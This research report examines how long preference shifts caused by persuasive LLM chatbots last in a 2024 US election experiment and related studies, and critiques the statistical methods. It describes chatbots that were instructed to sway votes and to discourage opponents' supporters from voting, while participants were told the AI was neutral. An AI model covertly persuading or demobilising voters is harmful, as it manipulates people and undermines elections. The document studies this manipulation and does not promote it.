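# How long chatbot-induced shifts in voters' candidate preference last

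## The election experiment and its follow-up survey

A chatbot that runs on a large language model can argue for a political candidate and respond to a voter's replies, which leaflets and television advertisements cannot do. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts a realistic estimate for the effect of political advertising at under one percentage point of vote choice. Recent experiments have found that a short conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions more than that, at least when researchers ask people straight afterwards. To learn whether the shift lasts long enough to matter on election day, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks later.

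The main evidence comes from an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election, which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). They had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and surveyed most of them again about six weeks later. Roughly a third of the shift in preference remained at that point. The design has a few odd features that affect how much we can conclude from that fraction.

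### Assignment and conversation

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two online services that pay people to take part in studies. The sample contained 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. The researchers acknowledge that people who join survey panels and choose to take part in AI studies may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

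Each participant first marked a preference on a scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump). In this report, "candidate preference" means this score. A pro-Harris chatbot succeeds when the score falls. Participants also estimated how likely they were to vote and named the candidate they would choose if the election were that day.

The researchers then randomly assigned which candidate the chatbot would support. They also randomly assigned whether the conversation would be about policy or personal character, to learn which kind of argument persuades better. People in the policy groups picked the issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, such as the economy or abortion rights. People in the character groups picked from 19 traits, such as integrity or competence. Everyone wrote a few lines on why the topic mattered and how the candidates differed on it.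 The software passed these answers to the chatbot, along with the person's preference score, intended vote and likelihood of voting.

The chatbot had two goals: to increase support for its candidate, and to make that candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely. Random assignment determined the first goal, but the second also depended on whom the participant already favoured. A Harris supporter in the pro-Trump group could therefore hear that Trump was the better choice and that voting might not be worth the effort. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the article before writing their commentary on it, raised this problem in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the file of referee reports and authors' replies. The article's authors replied that the mixed message may have weakened the effect, and they dropped the instruction to discourage voting from their later experiments.

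Otherwise, the chatbot's instructions were to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based. One AI agent decided whether a reply needed a web search, a second ran the search, and a third wrote the message. The conversation lasted three rounds and about eight minutes. Participants' opening messages averaged about 32 words, and later ones were slightly shorter. In October, the researchers looked for remaining effects of this single conversation.

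Lin and colleagues told participants that they would talk with an AI, that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the article, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but this does not match the procedure the authors describe. Nobody told participants this beforehand, though many presumably worked it out because the chatbot kept praising one candidate.

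### The immediate effect on preference

Right after the third round, participants answered the preference question again. The analysis of duration uses three preference scores for each person: t0 from before the conversation, t1 from just after it, and t2 from the follow-up survey. A person's immediate change is t1 − t0, and the change at follow-up is t2 − t0.

The immediate effect is the difference at t1 between people whom the researchers assigned to opposite chatbots. Lin and colleagues estimated it with a preregistered regression, meaning one that they had specified in a public plan before analysing the data:

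t1 = b0 + b1 × chatbot + b2 × t0 + b3 × focus + interaction terms

Here "chatbot" is 0 for pro-Harris and 1 for pro-Trump, and t0 and focus are rescaled so that zero is the sample average. The coefficient b1 is therefore the gap between two otherwise average participants who talked with opposite chatbots. This gap was 2.88 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.02 to 3.74. Excluding 65 people who failed an attention check raised it to 2.98.

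Controlling for t0, each person's starting score, makes the estimate of the effect much more precise. American voters' starting scores in 2024 were widely spread, with many at 0 or 100, and the two groups differed by chance by about 2 points before the conversations. The uncertainty on that difference was about 3.5 points either way, which is larger than the effect itself. Comparing only the scores after the conversation would have left much the same uncertainty and could easily have missed the effect. With t0 included, the equation accounts for 94% of the variation in t1, and a gap of under 3 points is clearly detectable.

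The 2.88 points are the difference between the group that talked with a pro-Trump chatbot and the group that talked with a pro-Harris one. No group talked with a neutral chatbot or with no chatbot, so the figure adds together a push towards Trump in one group and a push towards Harris in the other. If the two pushes were equally strong, each was about 1.4 points, and reading 2.88 as the distance one chatbot moved the average voter doubles the effect. Vargiu and Nai come close to this reading when they write that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2–3 points, which fits the gap between the groups better than the average shift in either one.

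The regression coefficients imply an average gap of about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and about 1.9 points when it was about personal character. Most of the movement came from opponents of the chatbot's candidate, partly because most supporters had started at or very near that candidate's end of the scale and had little room to move.

Press accounts disagree about which side's voters moved more. Waldron (2026), in Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in policy conversations the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reverses the sides, with Harris voters moving almost four points. Cornell's version is the one to trust because it comes from the senior authors' own university,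 Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* agrees on the direction, and the gap between the two chatbots in the regression widens the more a participant initially favoured Trump. Waldron also calls the 3.9-point shift roughly four times larger than the effect of traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020. That comparison applies to likely Trump voters in policy conversations, and the average participant moved much less.

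Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper, criticized the scale for forcing a contrast between two candidates about whom voters hold separate opinions. A score of 50 might mean equal liking, equal dislike or no interest in either, and making people weigh the candidates against each other might inflate the effect. The authors replied in the peer review file that the forced contrast gave the cleanest measure of what the chatbots were trying to change, and that answers to their separate question about vote choice, which offered other options, also shifted. The objection still limits what can be concluded from a shift of a point or two, since someone who goes from 100 to 98 will almost certainly vote as before.

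### The second survey

The main study ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, and the follow-up survey ran from 4 October to 2 November, closing three days before the election. Of the 2,306 people who had completed the main study, 1,936 came back, on average 41 days after their conversation. These figures come from the authors' reply to referees who had found the manuscript unclear about timing. The interval ranged from 30 to 63 days, so any single figure for what remained "over a month later" is an average across people surveyed about one month after their conversation and people surveyed about two months after.

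The second survey repeated the preference and voting questions and asked how closely participants had followed news about the candidates over the past month and what they remembered of the conversation. By then, several more weeks of a presidential campaign had passed. Because participants were randomly assigned, campaign events should, on average, have affected both groups equally, so they do not bias a comparison between the groups. They do add noise, because each person's t2 could change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

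The 370 people who did not return make up 16.05% of the sample. Such losses, known as attrition, do the most damage when they fall unevenly across groups, since the people left in one group are then no longer comparable with those left in the other. Lin and colleagues give the counts for each of the four groups, from which the return rates follow:

| Chatbot and focus | Completed main study | Returned | Return rate |
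|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Harris, personal character | 584 | 492 | 84.2% |
| Pro-Harris, policy | 590 | 498 | 84.4% |
| Pro-Trump, personal character | 559 | 472 | 84.4% |
| Pro-Trump, policy | 573 | 474 | 82.7% |

The return rates are close, and a regression predicting return from chatbot and focus found no detectable difference (p = .63 for the chatbot). Because groups can lose equal numbers of different kinds of people, the researchers also compared the returners on more than 20 characteristics recorded before the conversation. Only gender and ethnicity were clearly out of balance by the usual standard, and not by much. This is good evidence that the groups were still comparable after six weeks. Nobody measured the 370 people who did not return, so it is unknown whether they kept their shift.

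Another 151 of the 2,457 people who answered all the opening questions had left earlier, before finishing the main study. The platform saved no partial conversations, so it is unclear when they left. Some may have quit because the chatbot annoyed them, leaving a more persuadable sample. If many people had quit because they opposed the chatbot's candidate, the pro-Harris group would have ended up with more Harris supporters than the pro-Trump group, but the two groups showed no detectable difference in starting preference.

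### When participants learned the purpose

The researchers debriefed participants afterwards, disclosing that they had instructed the models to persuade people towards one of the candidates and to change their interest in voting. They warned participants that the messages were not impartial advice and directed them to official election websites and reliable news sources.

Whether the researchers debriefed participants before or after t2 affects how to interpret it, but they do not give the order. In the peer review file, they write only that they debriefed participants "prior to the election" for ethical reasons, to avoid affecting actual votes. Since the second survey closed on 2 November, this could mean either straight after the conversation or at the end of the follow-up. Waldron writes that participants were "fully debriefed afterward", which is no more specific.

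Some circumstantial but inconclusive evidence favours the earlier date for the debriefing. Lin and colleagues describe it in the methods for the main experiment but not in those for the follow-up. If the researchers had waited until the second survey, they would also have missed the 370 people who never came back, unless they wrote to them separately. Leaving those people without a debriefing would fit poorly with the aim of not influencing real votes.

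If participants were debriefed before the second survey, t2 measures the shift that remained after they learned that the seemingly neutral chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. Undisclosed persuasion might then last longer than the experiment suggests. If they were debriefed afterward, they answered the October survey without that correction, and t2 is a more direct guide to the effect a covert campaign could have, since it would not debrief anyone.

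### The experiments without a follow-up

The same article contains three further experiments: one with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic substances, one with 1,530 Canadians before the 2025 federal election, and one with 2,118 Poles before the 2025 presidential election. Under the standard instructions, the immediate gap in candidate preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots was 10.05 points in Canada and 9.94 in Poland. Each chatbot moved its own group by about 5 points. The supplementary information reports no follow-up survey for any of the three experiments, so all the article's evidence on duration comes from the national election in which the chatbots moved people least. It is unknown whether a ten-point gap fades at the same rate as a three-point one.

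## How much of the shift in candidate preference remained

Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift remained, using a regression that relates how far each person had moved right after the conversation to how far they were from their starting score at follow-up. They also compared the two groups directly in October, which gave a slightly smaller figure that they could not distinguish from zero. The choice of method matters because only the direct comparison rests on random assignment.

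### The persistence slope

In terms of the three preference scores, the regression is:

t2 − t0 = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

The coefficient b1 is the persistence slope. It would be 1 if everyone had kept all of their immediate change. It would be 0 if the changes had all worn off, because a person's immediate change would then not help predict where they stood in October. The authors interpret a value between 0 and 1 as the fraction of the change that persisted.

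Among the people who returned, the slope was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.44). Multiplying this by the immediate effect of 2.88 points gives a remaining gap of about 1.0 point between people who had talked with opposing chatbots, or about half a point per chatbot. In a preregistered check, the researchers assumed that the 16% who did not return had reverted fully to their starting scores. This lowered the slope to 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) and the remaining gap to about 0.7 points.

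The preregistered version of this regression did not control for t0. Lin and colleagues added that control afterwards to check that the link between the two changes was not a statistical artefact. Their concern was justified, but the control does not fully solve the problem.

### The randomised comparison at follow-up

The simpler method is to test whether the pro-Trump and pro-Harris groups still differed in October, ignoring what happened to each person at t1. The researchers reran their regression for the immediate effect with candidate preference at t2 as the outcome. They had not specified this analysis in advance. The gap between the groups was about 0.75 points, or 26% of the original effect (p > 0.1).

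Lin and colleagues also fitted a mediation model, which multiplies the chatbot's effect on preference at t1 by the effect of preference at t1 on preference at t2. This gave 0.82 points. They point out that this estimate is just the immediate effect multiplied by the persistence slope, so it is not a third piece of evidence, and it is misleading if the slope is.

| Method | Share of immediate effect | Scale points |
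|---|---|---|
| Persistence slope, returners only | 34% (23% to 44%) | about 1.0 |
| Persistence slope, non-returners assumed to have reverted | 25% (17% to 33%) | about 0.7 |
| Mediation, returners only | – | 0.82 (0.44 to 1.38) |
| Mediation, non-returners assumed to have reverted | – | 0.72 (0.43 to 1.16) |
| Randomised comparison at follow-up | 26% (p > 0.1) | about 0.75 |

The participants who dropped out had apparently shifted more than those who returned. In the mediation figures, dividing 0.82 by the slope of 0.34 gives an immediate effect of about 2.4 points among returners, compared with 2.88 in the full sample. If the 26% is also a share of the returners' smaller effect, the remaining gap was closer to 0.6 points than 0.75.

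### The case for the slope

Lin and colleagues prefer the slope mainly because it has more statistical power, which matters because a faded effect is harder to detect and the follow-up sample was smaller. They add that people whom the chatbot never moved have no shift to retain, so including them in a group comparison only adds noise. They also wanted to measure how much of the initial change lasted, whereas a group difference in October could include "sleeper effects", which appear only later.

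They supported this with simulations in which artificial participants received a starting score, a shift from the chatbot and a follow-up score that retained some fraction of the shift. The researchers varied the sample size from 500 to 2,000, the average effect from 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, the spread of individual effects, and the fraction retained from 0.1 to 0.9. They ran each of the 400 combinations 1,000 times. In every combination, the slope matched the true fraction on average. The slope was statistically significant in 85% of the combinations, and the group comparison was significant in 41%.

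They acknowledge that the slope is correlational and that something other than the chatbot could in principle push t1 and t2 in the same direction. They consider this very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated t0 from t1. An outside influence would have had to arrive in that time and still have an effect more than a month later. They also compare the method to the "surrogate index", a technique from economics for estimating long-term effects from short-term measures.

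### What ordinary noise does to the slope

The simulations add random noise only at t2, so the chatbot causes every difference between t0 and t1. Real people don't put a slider in exactly the same place twice, even when their opinion hasn't changed, and this variation is enough to produce a positive slope.

Suppose the chatbot had no influence on someone who answers 60 before the conversation and 66 after it. Both answers are imperfect measurements of the same opinion, so the best guess for their answer in October is around 63. In the regression, this would appear as a 6-point change, half of which persisted.

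The general case takes a few lines of algebra, which are this report's own arithmetic and not the authors'. Let each person have a stable attitude that varies across people with variance 1. Each of the three answers is that attitude plus independent noise with variance e, and the chatbot does nothing. Because the regression controls for t0, b1 is the same as the coefficient on t1 when t1 and t0 together predict t2. Both scores have variance 1 + e, and all three scores have covariance 1 with each other. With c as the coefficient on t0, least squares requires that

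(1 + e) × b1 + c = 1

b1 + (1 + e) × c = 1

The two equations are symmetrical, so b1 = c = 1/(2 + e). In the election experiment, the starting score and the experimental conditions accounted for 94% of the variation in t1, so e is about 0.03 and the slope is 0.49. Interpreting this slope as the paper does would lead to the conclusion that half of the effect had persisted, even if there had been no effect.

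The published slope of 0.34 and its entire confidence interval are below 0.49, so this model is too simple. If we extend it so that the conversation does move people, by amounts that vary as much as the noise does, but all of this movement is gone by October, the slope becomes 1/(3 + 2e), or about 0.33 with noise that fits the data. A slope almost identical to the published one can therefore arise even when none of the chatbot's effect remains.

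The model shows that a slope of 0.34 is compatible with complete decay, but it doesn't show that the effect disappeared. The slope would be the same if a third of the chatbot's effect lasted and the measurements at t0 and t1 had no noise. Many mixtures of noise, fading and lasting change would also produce it. The model also doesn't account for the ends of the scale, where many voters started and where noise can move answers in only one direction.

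The simulations could not have revealed this because they included no noise in t0 or t1. They also included no case in which persistence was zero, so they don't show how often the method finds persistence that isn't there. The eight-minute argument addresses a different problem, outside influences on t1 and t2. Noise in t0 can affect the result without any outside influence, because the regression subtracts the same imperfect t0 from both later scores. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction at all* (2025) describes a closely related problem, in which a change score and the starting score are mathematically related even when there is no real relationship, because both contain the starting score's measurement error. Controlling for t0 helps only in part, because t0 is a noisy measure of what the person thinks.

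The scale of the problem depends on how much of the immediate change came from random assignment. The confidence interval around the 2.88 points implies that individual t1 scores were typically about 10 points away from the regression's prediction. The assigned chatbot moved the average person only about 1.4 points in either direction, which accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in immediate change. The other 98% must be a mix of noise and real differences in how people responded to the conversation, but nobody can tell how much is noise without a group that had a neutral conversation.

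### The estimate without the control

Without the control for t0, Lin and colleagues list a slope for candidate preference of 0.72 (0.43 to 1.16), more than twice the 0.34 with it. If 0.72 is correct, leaving out the control makes a large difference, contrary to their statement that it makes virtually none.

This slope may well be a copying error. The estimate and both ends of its interval are identical to those of the mediation model with non-returners assumed to have reverted, which appears in the preceding section of the supplementary information. The interval is also lopsided, as intervals from the resampling method used for mediation often are, while the intervals for the other slopes are close to symmetrical. The true slope for the regression as preregistered is therefore uncertain. In the simple noise model above, it would be exactly 0.5 if the chatbot had no effect.

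### The slope in other experiments

Some of the same researchers have since used the slope in a study that did have control groups, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). They recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Half talked with a chatbot that argued against their belief. The rest either read a list of facts or talked with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs make better companions. About a month later, 872 of the participants answered questions about a more recent church shooting in Michigan and about other popular conspiracy theories.

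If the slope mainly measured what the debunking chatbot had achieved, it should be much lower in the control groups. It was not:

| Later belief | Slope, debunking group | Slope, control groups |
|---|---|---|
| Church shooting | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Other conspiracy theories | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The control figures are imprecise, and only the one for the church shooting differs significantly from zero. The fact list may also have changed some minds. Costello and colleagues expected similar slopes because they thought a change of belief should last to some extent whatever caused it. But noise would produce the same pattern, and their data don't show which explanation is correct.

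The results for the church shooting also show that the slope and the group comparison can lead to very different conclusions. People in the debunking group believed conspiracy theories about the shooting about as much as the controls did (a difference of 0.46 points on a 100-point scale, p = .75). Yet the slope for the whole sample was 0.12 and statistically significant, and the mediation model gave a significant indirect effect of 0.78 points. Someone who saw only those two results would conclude that the debunking had also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the new event.

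Costello and colleagues are more cautious about the slope than the election article is. They write that it is "not a causal effect per se", note that the model does not use random assignment, and treat the results as "merely suggestive evidence". Their defence against confounding is again that only minutes separated the first two measurements. Their study is an imperfect guide to the election experiment because the follow-up asked about different beliefs from those the chatbot had challenged, but the noise problem still applies, since it arises whenever the later answer is related to the attitude behind the first two answers.

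Lin also co-authored a field experiment that uses the slope, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed videos by Nigerian celebrities to X users who had previously engaged with ethnic hate speech. Hate posts fell by 2.5% relative to the control group during the campaign (p = 0.032), and the researchers report that about 75% of the reduction persisted over the next four months (p < 0.000001). The evidence that the effect lasted is oddly much stronger than the evidence that it happened at all, probably because the persistence figure draws on differences between users that have nothing to do with the videos. For example, someone who posts less in spring for personal reasons will probably post less in summer too.

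### Memory of the conversation and attention to news

Lin and colleagues found no clear difference in the persistence slope for candidate preference based on whether people remembered the conversation or how closely they followed the campaign. Differences were plausible because remembering the conversation might make the shift last longer, while the many competing messages heard by people who followed the campaign closely might make it fade faster.

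GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorted people's accounts of the conversation into those that recalled something and those that recalled nothing. The slope was 0.17 higher among people who recalled something, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.40. That difference would be substantial, since the overall slope was only 0.34, but the study was too small to tell whether it was real.

The slope fell by 0.003 for each additional point of attention to news on a 0–100 scale (p = .164), which would add up to 0.3 across the full scale. Both estimates are in the expected direction, but neither is precise enough to support a conclusion. They are also ambiguous in the same way as the slope itself, because people who pay close attention to politics may give steadier answers.

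### Whether the shifts were volatile

The slope shows that people whose scores moved further just after the conversation also tended, in October, to be further from their starting scores in the same direction. It doesn't show that the chatbot caused this, but the randomised comparison is better evidence of the chatbot's effect, and its best estimate is a remaining gap of about 0.75 points.

The estimate is imprecise. Lin and colleagues report p > 0.1 but no confidence interval. Given that p-value, the interval must run at least from −0.1 to 1.6 points, so the data are compatible with no remaining effect and also with more than half of the original one. If a third of the effect had persisted, a comparison this imprecise would have had at best slightly more than an even chance of detecting it. The non-significant result is therefore only weak evidence that the effect decayed to zero.

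In their *Nature* commentary, Vargiu and Nai accept the one-third figure without question and write that it goes against the intuitive critique that the initial shifts were volatile and ultimately inconsequential. As referees, they had said in the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that parts of the code, especially the simulation-based modelling, were more advanced than they were comfortable fully evaluating, and had suggested that a statistical expert look at them. The authors thanked them and updated the code repository. No referee questions the slope in the reports, and one describes the result as "at least one-third" remaining, although the confidence interval goes down to 23%.

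The slope is a poor test of whether people's answers were volatile, because volatile answers produce a high slope in the noise model. The randomised comparison could test this with a larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.75 points, the researchers would have needed at least 5,500 people to return, nearly three times as many as did.

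## Whether the effect reached vote intention and choice

A shift in candidate preference can change an election only if it changes who votes or how they vote. Lin and colleagues asked participants to estimate their chance of voting from 0 to 100 (voting likelihood) and to say which candidate they would vote for if the election were today (reported vote choice). Neither measure shows whether or how participants actually voted in November.

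Participants answered both questions before the conversation, right after it and again in October. Each gap below is the difference between people who talked with opposing chatbots, and a positive number means the difference was in the intended direction.

| Outcome | Immediate gap | Persistence slope | Randomised comparison at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting likelihood, Harris supporters | 2.13 points (1.11 to 3.15) | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.60) | 42% of original, about 0.9 points (p > 0.1) |
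| Voting likelihood, Trump supporters | 2.21 points (0.91 to 3.50) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) | 36% of original, about 0.8 points (p > 0.1) |
| Would vote for Harris | 3.06 percentage points (1.75 to 4.37) | 0.50 (0.36 to 0.65) | 2.97 percentage points (0.44 to 5.50) |
| Would vote for Trump | 2.22 percentage points (1.01 to 3.42) | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.78) | 0.04 percentage points (−2.55 to 2.64) |

### Voting likelihood

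The researchers analysed the two candidates' supporters separately because each chatbot had instructions to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other's. After the conversations, Harris supporters who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The gap among Trump supporters was almost the same size, with higher ratings from those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot.

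Most of the difference between the groups seems to have come from encouragement. People who talked with their own candidate's chatbot raised their estimates of how likely they were to vote by about 2.5 points, while people who talked with the opposing chatbot barely changed theirs. Discouragement may still have had an effect, because taking part in a study about an election might by itself make people say they are more likely to vote, and discouragement could have cancelled out that increase. A neutral conversation group would have shown whether this happened.

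At least half of each candidate's supporters had already put their chance of voting at 100, so their answers could not go any higher. Among those who started below 100, the gap was 5.16 points for Harris supporters and 4.02 for Trump supporters. Among those who started at 100, it was under 1 point for both. Lin and colleagues made this split after seeing the data, but it suggests the effect was larger among people who weren't certain they would vote.

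The later experiments provide weaker evidence that people become more likely to vote after talking with their own side's chatbot rather than the other side's. In Canada, there was no detectable increase among supporters of either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, became more likely to vote (4.40 points), but supporters of his opponent Karol Nawrocki did not (−2.04 points, not significant).

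At the US follow-up, the persistence slopes for voting likelihood were around 0.4. They fell to 0.27 for both groups of supporters when the researchers assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their starting answer. Ordinary noise in people's answers can produce these slopes, just as it can produce the one for candidate preference.

The randomised comparisons gave similar fractions but, as with candidate preference, the estimates were imprecise and not statistically significant. Each 95% interval must include zero and extend to at least three-quarters of the original effect, so the chatbots' effect on voting likelihood could have disappeared by October or mostly persisted.

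Among Harris supporters, the slope for voting likelihood was higher in people who followed election news more closely (p = .036), but the slope for candidate preference went in the opposite direction. This odd pattern did not appear among Trump supporters, and Lin and colleagues don't treat it as clear evidence of anything.

### Reported vote choice

In the peer review file *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an anonymous referee objected that someone who moves from 100 to 98 on the preference scale has conceded nothing tangible. The referee asked for an analysis of people who had switched sides, or a statement that there were few or none. The authors agreed that moving people at the extremes probably wouldn't affect votes, and pointed to their separate question about vote choice.

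The vote-choice question let participants choose Harris, Trump, a third-party candidate, one of three options for not voting, or "prefer not to say". The researchers hadn't preregistered vote choice as an outcome, so its results are exploratory. They ran separate regressions for choosing Harris and choosing Trump.

Immediately after the conversation, people in the pro-Harris group were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people in the pro-Trump group. People in the pro-Trump group were 2.22 points more likely to choose Trump. Like the gaps in candidate preference, these combine the effects of two chatbots. Compared with each group's own earlier answers, support for Harris rose by 2.13 points in the pro-Harris group (a net gain of about 25 people out of 1,174), and support for Trump rose by 1.41 points in the pro-Trump group (about 16 out of 1,132).

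This answers the referee's main worry, since at least some people changed the vote they said they would cast. It doesn't show how many switched from one candidate to the other. A net gain of 25 could mean that 25 people moved to Harris and nobody left her, or that 60 moved to her and 35 left. It could also come largely from people who had planned to stay at home. The authors' reply gives only these average effects, but the referee was satisfied with it.

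The gains were about as large among a candidate's existing supporters as among opponents, which is surprising because preferences shifted mostly among opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chatbots won over some opponents and persuaded some wavering supporters to vote.

The immediate effects were much larger in the other two national elections. In Canada, pro-Carney chatbots raised the share choosing his party by 8.43 percentage points and pro-Poilievre chatbots raised the share choosing his by 9.81, again comparing opposing groups. In Poland, the first-round figures were 9.48 for Trzaskowski and 6.25 for Nawrocki, and both were above 11 for a runoff between the two. Nobody surveyed these participants again, so it is unknown how long the changes lasted.

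### Vote choice at follow-up

In October, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 2.97 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one (p = .022). Of the five randomised comparisons at follow-up (candidate preference and the four outcomes in the table), only this one had a p-value below .05. If none of the effects had lasted, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 23% of the time.

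Lin and colleagues correct for multiple testing with q-values, which they added after another referee had twice asked for a correction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. A q-value estimates what share of the accepted results in a set of tests would be false positives if we accepted this result and every stronger one. They calculated q-values separately for candidate preference, voting likelihood and vote choice, and used 0.05 as the threshold. The vote-choice set contained 59 tests, of which about three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if there were no real effects.

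The Harris result has a q-value of .050, right at the threshold. Lin and colleagues call the effect significant, but there are two reasons to be more cautious. The 5% false discovery rate is an average over all the accepted results, and the weakest of them are more likely than average to be false. The set also includes the persistence slopes and repeated versions of the immediate analysis. Nearly all of these are highly significant, which lowers the q-value of a borderline result without adding evidence for it.

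The estimate is also suspiciously large. If it is accurate, 97% of the immediate effect on choosing Harris remained after six weeks, even though the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to about a quarter of its original size. Estimates that barely reach significance tend to be too high, so the true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than 2.97 points.

### Whether the effect lasted for only one candidate

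The data don't establish that only the pro-Harris chatbot had a lasting effect, although the 0.04-point gap for choosing Trump in October makes it look that way.

Neither figure measures the effect of a single chatbot, because both compare the same two groups. The 2.97 points are the difference in support for Harris between those groups, and some or all of it could come from the pro-Trump chatbot lowering support for Harris.

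The estimates are also too imprecise to show that the effect differed between the candidates. Both 95% intervals include every value from 0.44 to 2.64 points, so a true effect of 1.5 points for each candidate would fit the data well. Lin and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between the two estimates, which is needed because two estimates may not differ significantly from each other even when only one differs significantly from zero.

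The difference is 2.93 points. If the two estimates were independent, the published intervals would imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.7 to 6.6. They are not independent, because both come from the same people's answers to one question, and nobody could choose both candidates. This probably makes the true interval narrower, so a test on the individual answers might or might not find a statistically significant difference.

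Apart from small adjustments for starting answers, the 2.93 points are the difference between the groups in how many people chose either major candidate, so even a significant result would not necessarily mean that Harris's gains lasted. In October, the pro-Trump group had about 3 points fewer Harris voters than the pro-Harris group, almost exactly as many Trump voters, and about 3 points more people who chose a third party, not voting or no answer. This could be a real effect, because the pro-Trump chatbot was instructed to discourage Harris supporters from voting. However, the corresponding difference straight after the conversation was only 0.84 points. Most of the difference therefore appeared later, which makes chance a more likely explanation.

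The margin between the candidates matters most in an election. Added together, the two gaps show that the chatbots moved Harris's lead over Trump by 5.3 points immediately and by 3.0 points at follow-up. Under the same assumption of independence, the follow-up interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6, but the true interval is probably wider here because the two answers overlap. The best guess is that more than half of the effect on the margin remained, but the experiment can't rule out that none did.

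The persistence slopes alone would have led to a different conclusion, that the effect on choosing Trump was more durable than the effect on choosing Harris, because its slope was higher (0.63 against 0.50). Multiplying each slope by its immediate effect predicts that about 1.4 points remained for Trump and 1.5 for Harris. Both predictions are compatible with the randomised comparisons.

### Actual voting

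No one measured whether participants voted or for whom. A referee objected that the study had made "no direct assessment of real behavior", such as turnout or donations. The authors replied that they had debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing actual voting, and they acknowledged in a passage added to the article that they had only self-reports.

The debriefing was a reasonable ethical choice, but it may have weakened any effect on turnout. Voting records also don't show whom people voted for, so checking participants against them afterwards would not have filled the gap.

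The same referee doubted that a shift of 2–3 points on a scale would matter in a national election full of competing messages. The authors replied with the vote-choice results from all three countries and concluded that such chatbots could meaningfully influence elections if campaigns used them widely. However, all the figures they cited were measured immediately after the chatbot conversations.

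Self-reports may also be a poor substitute for measuring behaviour in this area. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which people talked with an AI about causes such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament and could then sign a real petition. In the first study, the conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on signing.

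*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which tested AI against professional fundraisers on real-money donations, cites earlier evidence that information-dense conversations are good at changing attitudes but less effective at getting people to take political action. The chatbots in the election experiment were told to be fact-based, and in Canada and Poland they moved preferences much less when the researchers told them to avoid facts. If the finding about political action extends to voting, the approach that shifted candidate preference may not be the best for changing turnout. However, signing a petition is much easier than voting, and the petition results don't show whether a conversation in August would still affect what someone does in November.

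## Comparison with conspiracy debunking and other AI persuasion experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the best-known earlier study of lasting AI persuasion, reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, with almost no decay after two months. In the election experiment, which Costello and Rand also worked on, the conversations were about as long, but only about a third of the shift in candidate preference seemed to last.

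### The conspiracy experiment

In January 2024, the researchers asked Americans on an online survey panel to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept 774 people after dropping anyone who hadn't described a conspiracy theory, who rated it below 50, or who thought the summary was inaccurate.

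They randomly assigned about 60% of these people to a three-round conversation in which the chatbot argued against the theory. The chatbot's instructions included the person's rating and their reasons for believing it. The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

Average belief started at about 84 in both groups. It fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). More than a quarter of the debunking group ended up below 50, compared with 2.4% of the controls. A second, larger experiment found an immediate effect of 12.3 points but had no follow-up.

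### The evidence at 10 days and two months

The researchers surveyed participants from the first experiment again after 10 days (631 people) and after two months (529 people). They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that handles repeated answers by giving each person their own baseline. To test durability, they compared the debunking group's average belief right after the conversation with its average at each follow-up. The average had moved by about 0.6 points at 10 days (p = .56) and by 0.03 points at two months (−2.24 to 2.31). The group's belief had originally dropped by about 18 points, so the data rule out a rebound of more than about an eighth of that drop.

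This result is precise, but it compares the debunking group with itself over time. The chatbot's effect is the gap between the two randomised groups, which would also shrink if belief fell in the control group. It probably did fall somewhat, because the researchers selected people who gave high ratings, and such people tend to give somewhat lower ratings the next time. Costello and colleagues also compared the two groups at each survey for this reason, but they based their claim that the effect didn't decay on changes within the debunking group.

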